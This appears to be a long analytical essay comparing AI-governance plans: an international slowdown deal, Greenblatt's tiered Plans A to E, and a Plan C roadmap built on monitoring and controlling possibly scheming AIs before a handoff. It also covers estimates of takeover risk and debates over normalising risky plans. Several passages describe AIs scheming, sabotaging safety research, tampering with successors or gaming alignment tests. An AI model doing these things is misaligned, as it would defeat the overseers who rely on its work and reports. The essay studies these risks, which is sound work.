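The slowdown is also dangerous because the world keeps building data centres. If the deal collapsed, a new race might begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. To prevent this, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its new ones in Canada, where the rival can easily reach them. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize China's data centres, and China would destroy the chips before those forces arrived. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after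 the nuclear doctrine.

During the early 2030s, companies train better models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the middle of the decade, they pause once their AIs match the best human experts in every field. Guards keep these AIs inside secure data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Vast numbers of the expert-level AIs work on alignment. By about 2040, people trust their AIs enough to hand over some authority, and superintelligence follows. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause can continue.

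Alexander gives several reasons for using the time this way instead of just stopping. Arms-control treaties tend to last a few decades at most. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips could reach its own intelligence explosion in a little over ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a few scattered computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors could no longer find them all.

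Even during the "slowdown", output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments cap growth at one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans have jobs in 2036–37. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 a year per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year on average.

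Many readers find these numbers hard to believe. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the economic model moves much too fast from AIs that can perform a task to robots that firms can legally and reliably use in place of workers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected dozens of responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), also finds the growth optimistic but thinks the recommendations would survive without it. The safety measures would, but the political bargain is less likely to, because Alexander's case for Plan A is that AI will create a surplus large enough to satisfy everybody, including people who want faster progress.

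### Where the recommendation ends and the forecast begins

The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was purely a forecast. They told readers that they were aiming for predictive accuracy and that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". They wrote it one period at a time without trying to reach any particular ending, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The first version ended with AI taking over. They then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, but did not present it as a plan.

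In Plan A, *AI 2040* recommends that governments adopt the deal and predicts what would happen if they did. It doesn't predict that they will adopt it, and puts the chance of something like the deal at 5% to 20%.

In practice it is hard to see where description stops and prescription starts. Alexander explains that the writers had the American government make only good choices, while China and everyone else behave as the writers would really expect. The forecast therefore depends on both a signature in 2029 and about a decade of wise American government afterwards. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, calls this "selective optimism". In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project concedes that it would have liked to separate description from prescription better, but says the difficulty comes with the format. It published a supplement on the plan's assumptions to help. Readers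 who skip the supplement could easily take the $1.6 million dividend as a prediction about 2035.

### Why recommend something unlikely?

The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the leading AI companies understand how dangerous their race is but carry on because they consider themselves a lesser evil than their rivals or Xi Jinping. Kokotajlo and his co-authors agree that people should generally choose the lesser evil, but they do not want to *advocate* a strategy with such a high chance of ending in extinction or dictatorship. They would rather advocate something good, which they say can happen if enough people do the same.

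This distinction is sound, because advocacy can add to the options that someone choosing has to pick from. Suppose ten influential people support an international deal no matter what, and ninety more would join if they expected at least half of the hundred to do so. A strategist who treats current support as fixed will correctly count ten supporters, but by concluding that the deal is hopeless and working on something else, the strategist helps keep support low. If the ninety expected each other to join, they would all join, without anyone's preferences changing. The argument applies only to people held back by low expectations, not to those who dislike the deal itself, and the AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies to oppose the deal strongly.

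Alexander argues that people cannot regulate or react sensibly without knowing what they are aiming for. Kokotajlo told him that Plan A should serve as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician suggests banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask where that would lead and whether the result would be at least as good as Plan A. Alexander also cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. Mowshowitz points to Covid, when governments adopted lockdowns and huge cash payments that had seemed impossible shortly before.

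An ideal plan can also help people who work on marginal improvements. The AI Futures Project lists smaller steps it would like now, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers. Kokotajlo also urges engineers to develop the monitoring devices a deal would need. Someone who assumed there would never be a deal would have much less reason to build them.

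### Scenario scrutiny

Plan A is written as a story partly to help find its flaws. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes a procedure in which someone with a proposal tries to write a detailed and plausible story where it makes the world better. At every step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that all the actors have already done whatever best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. If an actor is passing up an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why. Other people then challenge the story by asking, for example, what happens if alignment is harder than expected, or if the head of the company secretly wants to be a dictator.

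"Beat China in the AI race" does badly on this test, because the story has to continue after the victory. Suppose the United States gets there first and China is a year behind and racing to catch up. The writer has to decide whether the Americans sabotage the Chinese projects, share the technology or just enjoy a year of growth, and the slogan doesn't help with that choice. Laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause have a different problem. If a company has an AI it doesn't trust and a rival two months behind, the threat of a lawsuit will hardly affect its decision when the outcome it fears would leave nobody able to bring one.

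The AI Futures Project accepts that liability laws could still be a useful part of a larger package. For marginal policies like these, it suggests a variation in which the writer adds the policy to their default picture of the future and sees whether the ending changes. If it doesn't, the writer should look for a future in which the policy does matter, then ask how likely that future is. One could test Shlegeris's and Karnofsky's proposals the same way.

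The procedure exposed a serious flaw in the draft of Plan A. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform human programmers. They realised that such an agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. This also changed what they wanted governments to do now. Someone making a general call for a treaty could easily have overlooked the problem.

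Scenarios also have drawbacks. A story follows a single path and doesn't show which events the writer is confident about. Vivid detail makes events feel more probable than they are, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. A story that depends on ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, has only about an 11% chance of happening (0.8^10), though it may feel much more likely to someone who has just read it. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* instead describes five futures, all without policy intervention by the British government, so that officials can test a policy against each one. This is a better way to check whether a policy is robust, but it is less useful for checking whether the parts of a large plan fit together.

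The procedure didn't catch everything, either. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, 1a3orn points out that Plan A has elaborate arrangements for detecting violations and destroying chips, but no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the plan's scenario, when the two countries disagree in 2031, their presidents shout at each other over the phone. Agreements like the World Trade Organization's normally have procedures so that the stronger party doesn't simply get its way, and 1a3orn doubts that either country would put its economy at its rival's mercy without them. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include, that he would welcome a better design, and that transparency plus muddling through would still improve on the present.

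In the extracts from his July interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he compares Plan A to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials would be in constant contact, much as the allies were even while the Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project. But the allies agreed on who the enemy was, whereas the two governments in the 2031 dispute disagree about whether there is any danger. The plan has no method for resolving that disagreement, so its writers relied on a phone call that happened to go well.

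In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026), written the day after Plan A was published, co-author Thomas Larsen asks for equally detailed scenarios of competing plans. He lists an indefinite halt, treaties that limit the number of chips, a single international AI project, and a version in which the United States regulates its own companies first. He also takes up Tom Davidson's criticism that Plan A would pile up "dry tinder", meaning computing power that could feed a new race. A variant could limit computing power directly. Within three weeks of Plan A's publication, Kokotajlo himself was arguing for a different opening move, in which the United States regulates at home first and then invites China to match it.

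### Less ideal and more ideal plans

Plans can be more or less ideal. The announcement's subtitle calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of", and in the story governments adopt it imperfectly and only just in time. Even under Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to the similar odds in Russian roulette.

Two earlier proposals are stricter than Plan A. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, would have countries prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years while they set up institutions to control the technology. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of what *AI 2027* lists for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The treaty would also restrict research on making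 AI more capable, which Plan A lets companies continue until their models match human experts.

The choice between Plan A and a long halt depends mostly on forecasts. The AI Futures Project says people should prefer a halt if they expect the agreement to last and think more capable AIs would do little for safety research or would be too dangerous to use. They should prefer Plan A if they expect the agreement to break down and think such AIs would be helpful and safe. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would succeed because he expects people who use AIs for alignment research to settle on wrong answers. He still thinks trying it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a halt. In a discussion with readers on LessWrong, one of the AI Futures Project's co-authors says a halt "might even be better than Plan A". People who write down what should happen therefore still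 have to predict how long treaties will last and what AI will be able to do.

### Would Plan A be good if it happened?

Some critics would oppose Plan A even if they thought governments could carry it out. The writer Ramez Naam sets out the underlying worry in *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026). He contrasts a "singleton", one supremely powerful AI built by supposedly trustworthy people, with a "plural" world where almost everyone has access to powerful AIs. The plural world would be messy and sometimes dangerous. But Naam argues that some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. He therefore places the burden of proof on people who want to give up pluralism.

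The essay doesn't mention Plan A, which is also meant to prevent a single winner. But Naam objects to Plan A in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes. Naam grants that the plan's intentions are anti-authoritarian, but calls its controls "a recipe for authoritarianism" and says they violate the spirit of the American constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches.

1a3orn points out that the controls would give governments physical access to the data passing through nearly all AI chips. Plan A includes a category of use in which companies keep no record of what customers ask, but 1a3orn reports that it is limited to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) worldwide. Another 100 million could offer this privacy only with some probability, and 100 billion could not offer it at all. If all of that capacity were in use, privacy would be guaranteed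 for about one millionth of it. 1a3orn also expects governments to drop the privacy rules, because the rest of the deal would work without them.

Krier raises similar fears about state power, and the AI Futures Project replies that the American government already has most of this power. It can find out what happens in data centres, take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, and use export controls to stop a model's release. Under Plan A, the public and other countries would see much more of what the government sees. Companies would stay private, and governments would enforce several of the limits through tradable permits. The AI Futures Project concedes that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real downside for anyone who expects them to misuse the power.

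Kokotajlo also told 1a3orn that Plan A would still work reasonably well with far more private use and no ban on open weights, and that surveillance would probably be worse if the race continued. This is a good answer to people who prefer the race, but a weaker one to people comparing Plan A with the freedoms they have today. A government must currently demand records from a company, but under Plan A it would already have a tap on the hardware. Another commenter argued that every such plan has a near-identical version in which the people in charge keep more power for themselves, and that they would choose that version. Kokotajlo replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, is much better than one dictator.

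Plan A would also delay whatever good superintelligence could do by ten years. Alexander responds that even with the delay, the world would have triple-digit growth and a cure for cancer by 2035, which is faster progress than most enthusiasts expect without a slowdown. That reply depends on the growth forecast. People who expect AI to change the economy gradually will see large, certain costs and no explosion of wealth to make up for them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this is the main source of disagreement. He thinks opposing Plan A makes perfect sense if AI is a normal technology, but no sense if superintelligence is possible by 2030 and almost guaranteed by 2040. He doesn't know which is true, so he suggests that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them much more open to a slowdown.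 Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anybody would honour the agreement, since people have rushed past earlier red lines with little hesitation.

The privacy objection doesn't fit Buterin's division. As AI becomes more powerful, more of business, science and politics will pass through it, so a government could learn more by tapping the chips.

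## Ranking plans by political will

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but puts the chance of such a deal at 20% at most, so people who agree with the recommendation still need to know what to do if governments ignore it. Ryan Greenblatt worked on that question before he co-wrote *AI 2040*. He prepares a plan for each level of political will instead of choosing between the likely course and the ideal. Political will here means how much cost and delay governments and companies will accept for safety. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) covers five levels, including a Plan E for the case in which hardly anybody is trying.

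| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What fits in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Extensive safety research while AI capabilities rise slowly |
| B | The US government, which secures the extra time | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company, which burns its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and perhaps "janky" handoff |
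| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Getting safety research out of AIs with limited computing power, and preparing a handoff that is plausibly safe |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Raising political will |

A handoff means letting AIs manage the rest of AI development, including the design of their own successors and the big strategic decisions.

Greenblatt puts takeover risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A is roughly 15%, but it covers every kind of total catastrophe. After weighing how likely and how risky each plan is, Greenblatt advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Nine months later he put his name to a long case for Plan A. The two positions are compatible because the case for Plan A is about what governments should do, while his earlier advice is about where an extra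 person's work does the most good.

The levels describe circumstances more than choices. A safety researcher at an AI company cannot pick Plan A, and can only find out how much political will there is and use it well. Like Shlegeris, Greenblatt tries to make the best of whatever situation developers end up in. But Greenblatt also writes down what should happen at each level, including levels he thinks are unlikely.

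Preparing several plans protects against being wrong about the world. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy to work. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. Greenblatt's plans share some conditions, so having several of them protects less than it might seem to. Plans A, C and D all rely on AIs to do much of the alignment research, so all three would be at risk if nobody could get trustworthy research from AIs.

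### A roadmap for Plan C

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen worked out one of the lower levels in an alignment roadmap, a supplement to *AI 2040* that they describe as a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals. Its leaders will slow down for several months to reduce takeover risk, but they lean towards proceeding and will accept a large risk to improve their chances of winning. The roadmap is a recommendation, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to do something much less reasonable. Even if a company follows it, they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

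The company spends the first phase preparing, and this phase ends roughly when AIs triple the labour going into AI research. From then on, AIs are capable enough to cause serious problems if they are scheming, but also very useful for safety work, so the company must guard against them while using them. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most about an AI that tampers with its successors so that they share its goals, and next about one that sabotages safety research. They want the company to rely on "control", which means monitoring and restricting AIs closely enough that they cannot do great harm even if they try.

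The company keeps improving its AIs until they are capable enough to take over all the remaining work, provided they can also be made trustworthy. Then it pauses and uses up most of its lead. Greenblatt and Larsen, like Alexander, want the pause to come late so that very capable AIs can help with the research, and they think control can keep the risk fairly low until then. During the pause, researchers try to rule out scheming, partly by studying AIs they have made to resemble schemers. They also test whether the AIs do good work on questions whose answers are hard for people to check. If the results are good enough, the company hands the remaining work over to the AIs. It keeps some of its lead because, once in charge, they will also need time to proceed carefully.

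Greenblatt expects AIs to speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety results are harder to check. In one of his estimates, the multiplier for safety labour is the multiplier for capabilities labour raised to the power of 0.6. AIs that multiplied capabilities labour by 15 would then multiply safety labour by about 5 (15^0.6 ≈ 5.1), so such a six-month pause would hold about two and a half years' worth of safety labour. The real gain would probably be smaller, because research also needs computing power and good judgment, which don't grow at the same rate. Plan A would give researchers similar AI help for years.

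The roadmap also includes ways out of Plan C. The company can use its AIs to develop the verification technology that an international deal would need, and to demonstrate dangers that might persuade governments to slow down. If it catches an AI scheming, it should tell the public and use the evidence to push for Plan A. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that governments may still not be persuaded. The company then has to be ready to keep deploying AIs that are probably scheming against it.

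Greenblatt and Larsen also discuss a more drastic option, in which the company stops improving its AIs, lets its rivals overtake it, and spends everything it has on safety research that the new leader might use. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to this, but they find it plausible that, in hindsight, people will see it as the obviously right thing to have done.

Some people reject the handoff itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, asks how far the companies' plans amount to letting their AIs take over the world for good reasons. He thinks the suggested alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last, and that the only plan he knows of that isn't at least as doomed as a handoff is not to build superintelligence. The roadmap partly supports him. Its main alternative to a handoff is to copy human brains into computers so that people can think as fast as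 AIs. Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with powerful AIs and an enormous budget, and calls it almost hopeless in Plan C. So someone who rules out a handoff has little reason to prepare for Plan C and a strong reason to work for a halt.

### Adding up the risk

To decide which plan to work on, people need to compare raising the odds of a better plan with making a worse one safer. Let p be the probability that the world ends up in a given plan and r the takeover risk under that plan. The total risk R is the sum over all the plans:

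R = Σ p·r

The figures in this example are invented, and leave out Plan E for simplicity:

| Plan | Probability (p) | Takeover risk (r) | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| C | 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | | 37.25% |

Moving one percentage point of probability from D to A lowers total risk by 0.45 points, because the risk in those futures falls from 50% to 5%. Cutting D's risk by one point, from 50% to 49%, lowers total risk by 0.5 points, because D happens half the time. With these figures, the two changes reduce risk by nearly the same amount.

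Suppose that a campaign for Plan A moves that one point but also raises Plan C's risk by two points, perhaps because safety-minded people leave the company that would have carried out Plan C. The side effect adds 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 points to total risk. Total risk then rises from 37.25% to 37.5%, so the campaign does net harm. It would have to move about 1.6 points of probability to offset the side effect. Alexander believes many actions for Plan A have side effects like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts the general point but thinks modest efforts could help both plans.

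A campaign can also do some good without achieving its aim. If it only makes one company more careful, and so moves a point of probability from D to C, it still saves 0.2 points.

The exact risk under Plan A matters fairly little. Moving a point from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk by 0.45 points with the invented 5%, 0.43 with Greenblatt's 7%, and 0.35 with Kokotajlo's 15%. Moving a point to Plan A from Plan E, which is at the bottom of Greenblatt's scale with a risk of 75%, lowers it more, by 0.68 points.

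The risk under the default matters much more. In his 2023 talk *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, Shlegeris puts the chance of AI takeover at 10% to 20%. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control if the current race continues. To see how much these different estimates matter, we can hold D's probability at 50% and A's risk at 5%, then compare moving one percentage point of probability from D to A with making a small improvement to safety within D. The improvement raises the quality of the effort by 0.1 on the S-shaped curve Karnofsky uses for the chance of success.

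| Takeover risk under Plan D | Points saved by moving one point from D to A | Points saved by the small improvement within D |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.25 |

At 15%, the improvement within D is worth about six times as much as the shift in probability, but at 95%, the shift is worth more than three times as much as the improvement. So people who agree about every policy's effects on companies and governments can still disagree about what to work on, because they disagree about how dangerous the default is.

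The table leaves out tractability, meaning how much a given amount of effort can achieve. Someone who puts the risk under Plan D at 95% but is ten times better at machine learning than at politics might still do more good with technical work. Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on Plans C and D is most convincing for people who can influence an AI company from the inside.

### How dangerous is the default?

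Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its current models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment which is pervasive but unnoticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from more limited misalignment. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" previously, according to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

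METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agree, as their best guess, that the risk is low. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and are not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

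This matters for the sum because the r for each plan is the risk over the whole period in which AI becomes powerful, not just the risk from this summer's models. If Anthropic's models were safe because the company had aligned them well, that would be some reason to expect the next ones to be safe too. But safety that comes from limited capabilities disappears as the models improve, and the companies are trying to improve them. So METR's verdict is reassuring about the summer of 2026 but gives little reason to choose a low figure for Plan D. It doesn't support a high figure either, because the models may be aligned even though nobody has shown that they are.

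The limits may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

All the takeover figures, including Greenblatt's, are guesses. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently put an upper limit on the risk, even for the next few months.

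Some of the conclusions hold even if the figures are rough. Moving probability from D to A helps as long as D is riskier than A, which few people dispute. The benefit of cutting D's risk by one percentage point depends only on how likely D is, so that comparison doesn't need an estimate of D's risk. But the figures are too rough to justify choosing a career based on the difference between 0.5 and 0.45. The estimates of side effects are the weakest part, because a small error about C's risk can change whether a campaign appears useful or harmful, and nobody has measured how much a campaign for Plan A changes what happens inside companies.

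### One scale for several kinds of will

Governments and companies can differ in how much political will they have, but ranking the plans from A to E suggests that it is a single quantity. A worried government may face reckless companies, or a cautious company may face a government that wants it to hurry. Greenblatt and Larsen's Plan C covers two quite different situations, one in which a responsible company acts by itself and one in which the US government regulates all its companies as strictly as it can without losing to China. Alexander uses "Plan C" even more broadly, for nearly everything that isn't a global pause.

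The same political will can also produce different amounts of delay in different circumstances. Plan C requires a lead of at least two months, and CA23 estimates that Anthropic would have less than one. A company in that position could be willing to use up its whole lead and still have hardly more time than the small team in Plan D. If Chinese developers instead depend mostly on models and methods stolen from American companies, the roadmap points out that an American slowdown would have almost no downside, because it would slow China down as well. Better information would be enough to persuade a government to accept that kind of delay, even if it cared no more about safety than before.

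A conditional pause is especially hard to place. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capabilities research, define the pause on its own terms, and move the staff to alignment and product work. If others don't follow, the company resumes training. The first step takes about as much will as Plan C, but its purpose is to bring about something closer to Plan A. If the pause fails, the company has used up part of the lead it would have wanted for Plan C. Irving concedes that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. The pause changes several values of p and r in the sum at once, so asking which plan it belongs to doesn't help much in judging it.

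### Could a published fallback lower ambition?

Vitalik Buterin objects to the kind of strategy that Plan C recommends. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares Alexander's version of Plan C with a much more jingoistic case for American AI dominance and concludes that they are the same in practice. Both hold that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that the good guys should therefore get it first. He has only medium confidence in his argument.

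Unlike a Plan D company, a Plan C company stops near the end and uses up its lead. Until then the two look much alike, since both are racing. A company with no intention of stopping could use a published Plan C to make its racing sound responsible, and outsiders would find out only when it didn't pause. Governments might also work less hard for a treaty if they believed a careful company was already handling the problem. Greenblatt and Larsen's warning that their plan probably ends in takeover should discourage this among people who read it.

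The invented example shows roughly how large the effect would have to be. Suppose the roadmap lowers C's risk by three points, from 30% to 27%. That lowers overall risk by 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 points. Each point of probability that its publication shifts from A to D adds 0.45 points of risk, so publishing it does net harm only if it lowers Plan A's chances by more than about 2.3 points, nearly half of the original 5%. One technical supplement is unlikely to have that much influence. But if most of the field turned to fallback planning and politicians took this to mean experts had given up on a treaty, the drop could easily be that large.

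## Whether describing a bad plan makes it seem acceptable

Buterin worries that publishing Plan C could make racing look responsible. Such normalization, in which describing a practice makes people more willing to accept it, could happen with any plan its author dislikes. Shlegeris's 2023 talk is a good test case, because he later decided he had described a terrible plan far too calmly.

### Shlegeris's second thoughts

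When Shlegeris published the transcript, he added a preface saying he had one major regret: his attitude to the plan's risks now seemed "way too blasé". He put the chance of takeover under a plan like his at 10–20%, and called it totally unacceptable for companies to impose that much risk on the world by themselves. The benefits of AI might be massive, but he didn't think getting them a decade sooner was worth that risk.

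He wished he had opened the talk by saying "This is not the plan that humanity deserves" and then telling developers in Magma's position to put a lot of effort into finding alternatives to deploying their dangerous models. He thought following the plan made sense only in exceptionally dire circumstances, after society had already failed badly to coordinate.

Shlegeris explained how he had lost sight of this. He used to think the risk was much higher, so 10–20% felt low. He spent a lot of time arguing with people whose estimates were far above his, so he fell into the role of showing that a plan was more likely to work than they thought. Because he saw his job as helping developers make the best of their situation, he often didn't think about whether the situation was acceptable. He realised his mistake mostly by talking to Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. Barnes was working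 on safety standards for AI companies, and Shlegeris thought a plan like his probably couldn't meet the standards she wanted.

By then he had also become more hopeful that companies could be much more careful. He found it plausible that people should aim for enough coordination to reduce takeover risk to 1% rather than settle for about 10%. Companies could automate research and development over a decade instead of a year, and find much better arguments for the safety of their AIs than the coarse tests in his talk. If a takeover killed everyone, the difference between 10% and 1% would mean more than 700 million expected deaths.

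Shlegeris still defended the work. He thought companies would probably do something even riskier, so it was worth making sure they did at least this well, even if the plan was unacceptable.

The talk could also mislead people about how many researchers agreed with it. Its title referred to "the current alignment plan", and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained that this made the proposal sound like a consensus. Shlegeris told his audience about the complaint. He said his claims were not very controversial among people whose worry about takeover led them to do empirical alignment research, but were much more controversial among users of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety.

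### How a description could do harm

A calm description could make a bad plan more acceptable in at least three ways. First, readers will reasonably assume that a detailed plan is a recommendation, because people seldom work out the details of a plan they think nobody should follow. Shlegeris made this inference easier by mixing predictions of what developers would do with claims about what they should do.

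The plan can also become the reference point for judging everything else. Next to a reckless company, a company with a 10% chance of losing control of its AI looks responsible, and people who want to slow AI down for a decade to reduce that chance to 1% look like extremists. This can happen even if nobody approves of the plan. It happened to Shlegeris, who compared 10–20% with his own earlier estimates and those of the people he argued with.

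The third danger is that a forecast of racing gives each company a reason to race. Suppose a company values the outcome in which it and its rival both hold back at 10, and the outcome in which it alone holds back at 0. It values racing alone at 7 and racing against the rival at 4. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, the company does better by holding back when

10q > 7q + 4(1 − q)

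which means when q is above 4/7, or about 57%. A company that puts q at 70% will hold back. If a respected analyst persuades it that the chance is only 50%, it will race, and the rival will then have a better reason to race too. But this works only on companies that would like to hold back if others did. If the company valued racing alone at 12, it would race whatever it expected, and the forecast would make no difference.

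### The "pragmatic middle ground"

In the autumn of 2023, people in AI safety argued about whether a moderate proposal was making a stricter one look extreme. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a developer states what level of AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. For example, the developer might test whether a model could help somebody build a bioweapon. If it could, the developer would have to stop users from getting that help before deploying the model, and protect the weights from theft before developing more models like it.

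METR originally called these policies a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who want moratoriums and people who think it is too early to worry, in wording preserved in the forum post *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a post by Connor Leahy and Gabe, objected to this. They wanted all progress towards AGI to stop, and thought many people in AI safety privately agreed but were much louder in supporting scaling policies. As a result, they wrote, people kept telling them that they were a minority and that there was an acceptable way to continue. They also accused Amodei of using Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. In the podcast interview they were referring to, Amodei described building as fast as possible as the opposite extreme and expressed some sympathy for both sides, but said a pause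 made little sense to him.

Whether a policy seems moderate depends on what people compare it with. A scaling policy looks moderate when the alternatives are a moratorium and business as usual, but someone who thinks no company may gamble with everyone's lives would see it as permission to gamble. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, Simeon Campos also objected to the name. He suggested that "catastrophic scaling" might be more apt for a policy that can't rule out a 1% risk of extinction, and proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead.

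Leahy and Gabe had good evidence that opponents used the framing against them, since they heard it themselves, but much less evidence that it changed anyone's mind. One commenter pointed out that people who didn't call for a stop might not believe in one. The framing also didn't make slower AI development permanently unthinkable. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for a coordinated slowdown, though he still rejected a pause.

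METR edited its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) within a month, changing the heading about a middle ground to "Broad appeal". It added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". METR explained in a footnote that readers had worried the text gave the impression that conditional pauses were as good as an immediate pause, if the world could reliably achieve one. METR corrected the framing without changing the policies it had proposed.

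The proposal also includes a forecast of racing. METR suggested that a developer might continue past its own limits if it believed that other developers' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways to prevent it. But if every developer has such a clause and expects the others to use it, all of them may continue. As its main protection, METR would require a developer that used the clause to say openly to its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe, and to keep working with governments on limits for everyone.

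### Wood thieves and electricity bills

Psychologists have studied whether describing bad behaviour encourages it. They distinguish descriptive norms (beliefs about what people commonly do) from injunctive norms (beliefs about what people approve of). *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) compared the two in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were taking more than a ton of fossilised wood a month.

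Over five weekends, the researchers placed 20 marked pieces of wood along each of three paths, put a sign at the start, and counted the missing pieces two hours later. They rotated four signs among the paths, and 2,655 visitors took part.

| Message on the sign | Marked pieces stolen |
|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% |
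| Please leave the wood in the park | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 1.67% |

Theft was significantly higher with the sign about past thieves (7.92%) than with the other three combined (4.00%). This fits the idea that people copy what they think others do, even when the sign clearly presents it as a problem. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the higher rate comes from only 19 stolen pieces out of 240. The most direct test compares the two signs about past visitors' behaviour, and they differed by only about seven pieces, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The researchers also counted pieces rather than thieves, so one family could account for most of the difference.

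Cialdini and colleagues' experiment also had no path without a sign. A separate experiment from 1998, *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park*, found a theft rate of 2.1% in its control condition. The two experiments probably differed in more than their signs, because comparing them directly would imply that even a polite request to leave the wood alone more than doubled theft. So Cialdini and colleagues' experiment shows that a direct "don't" works better than a report of bad behaviour, but doesn't show that the report is worse than saying nothing.

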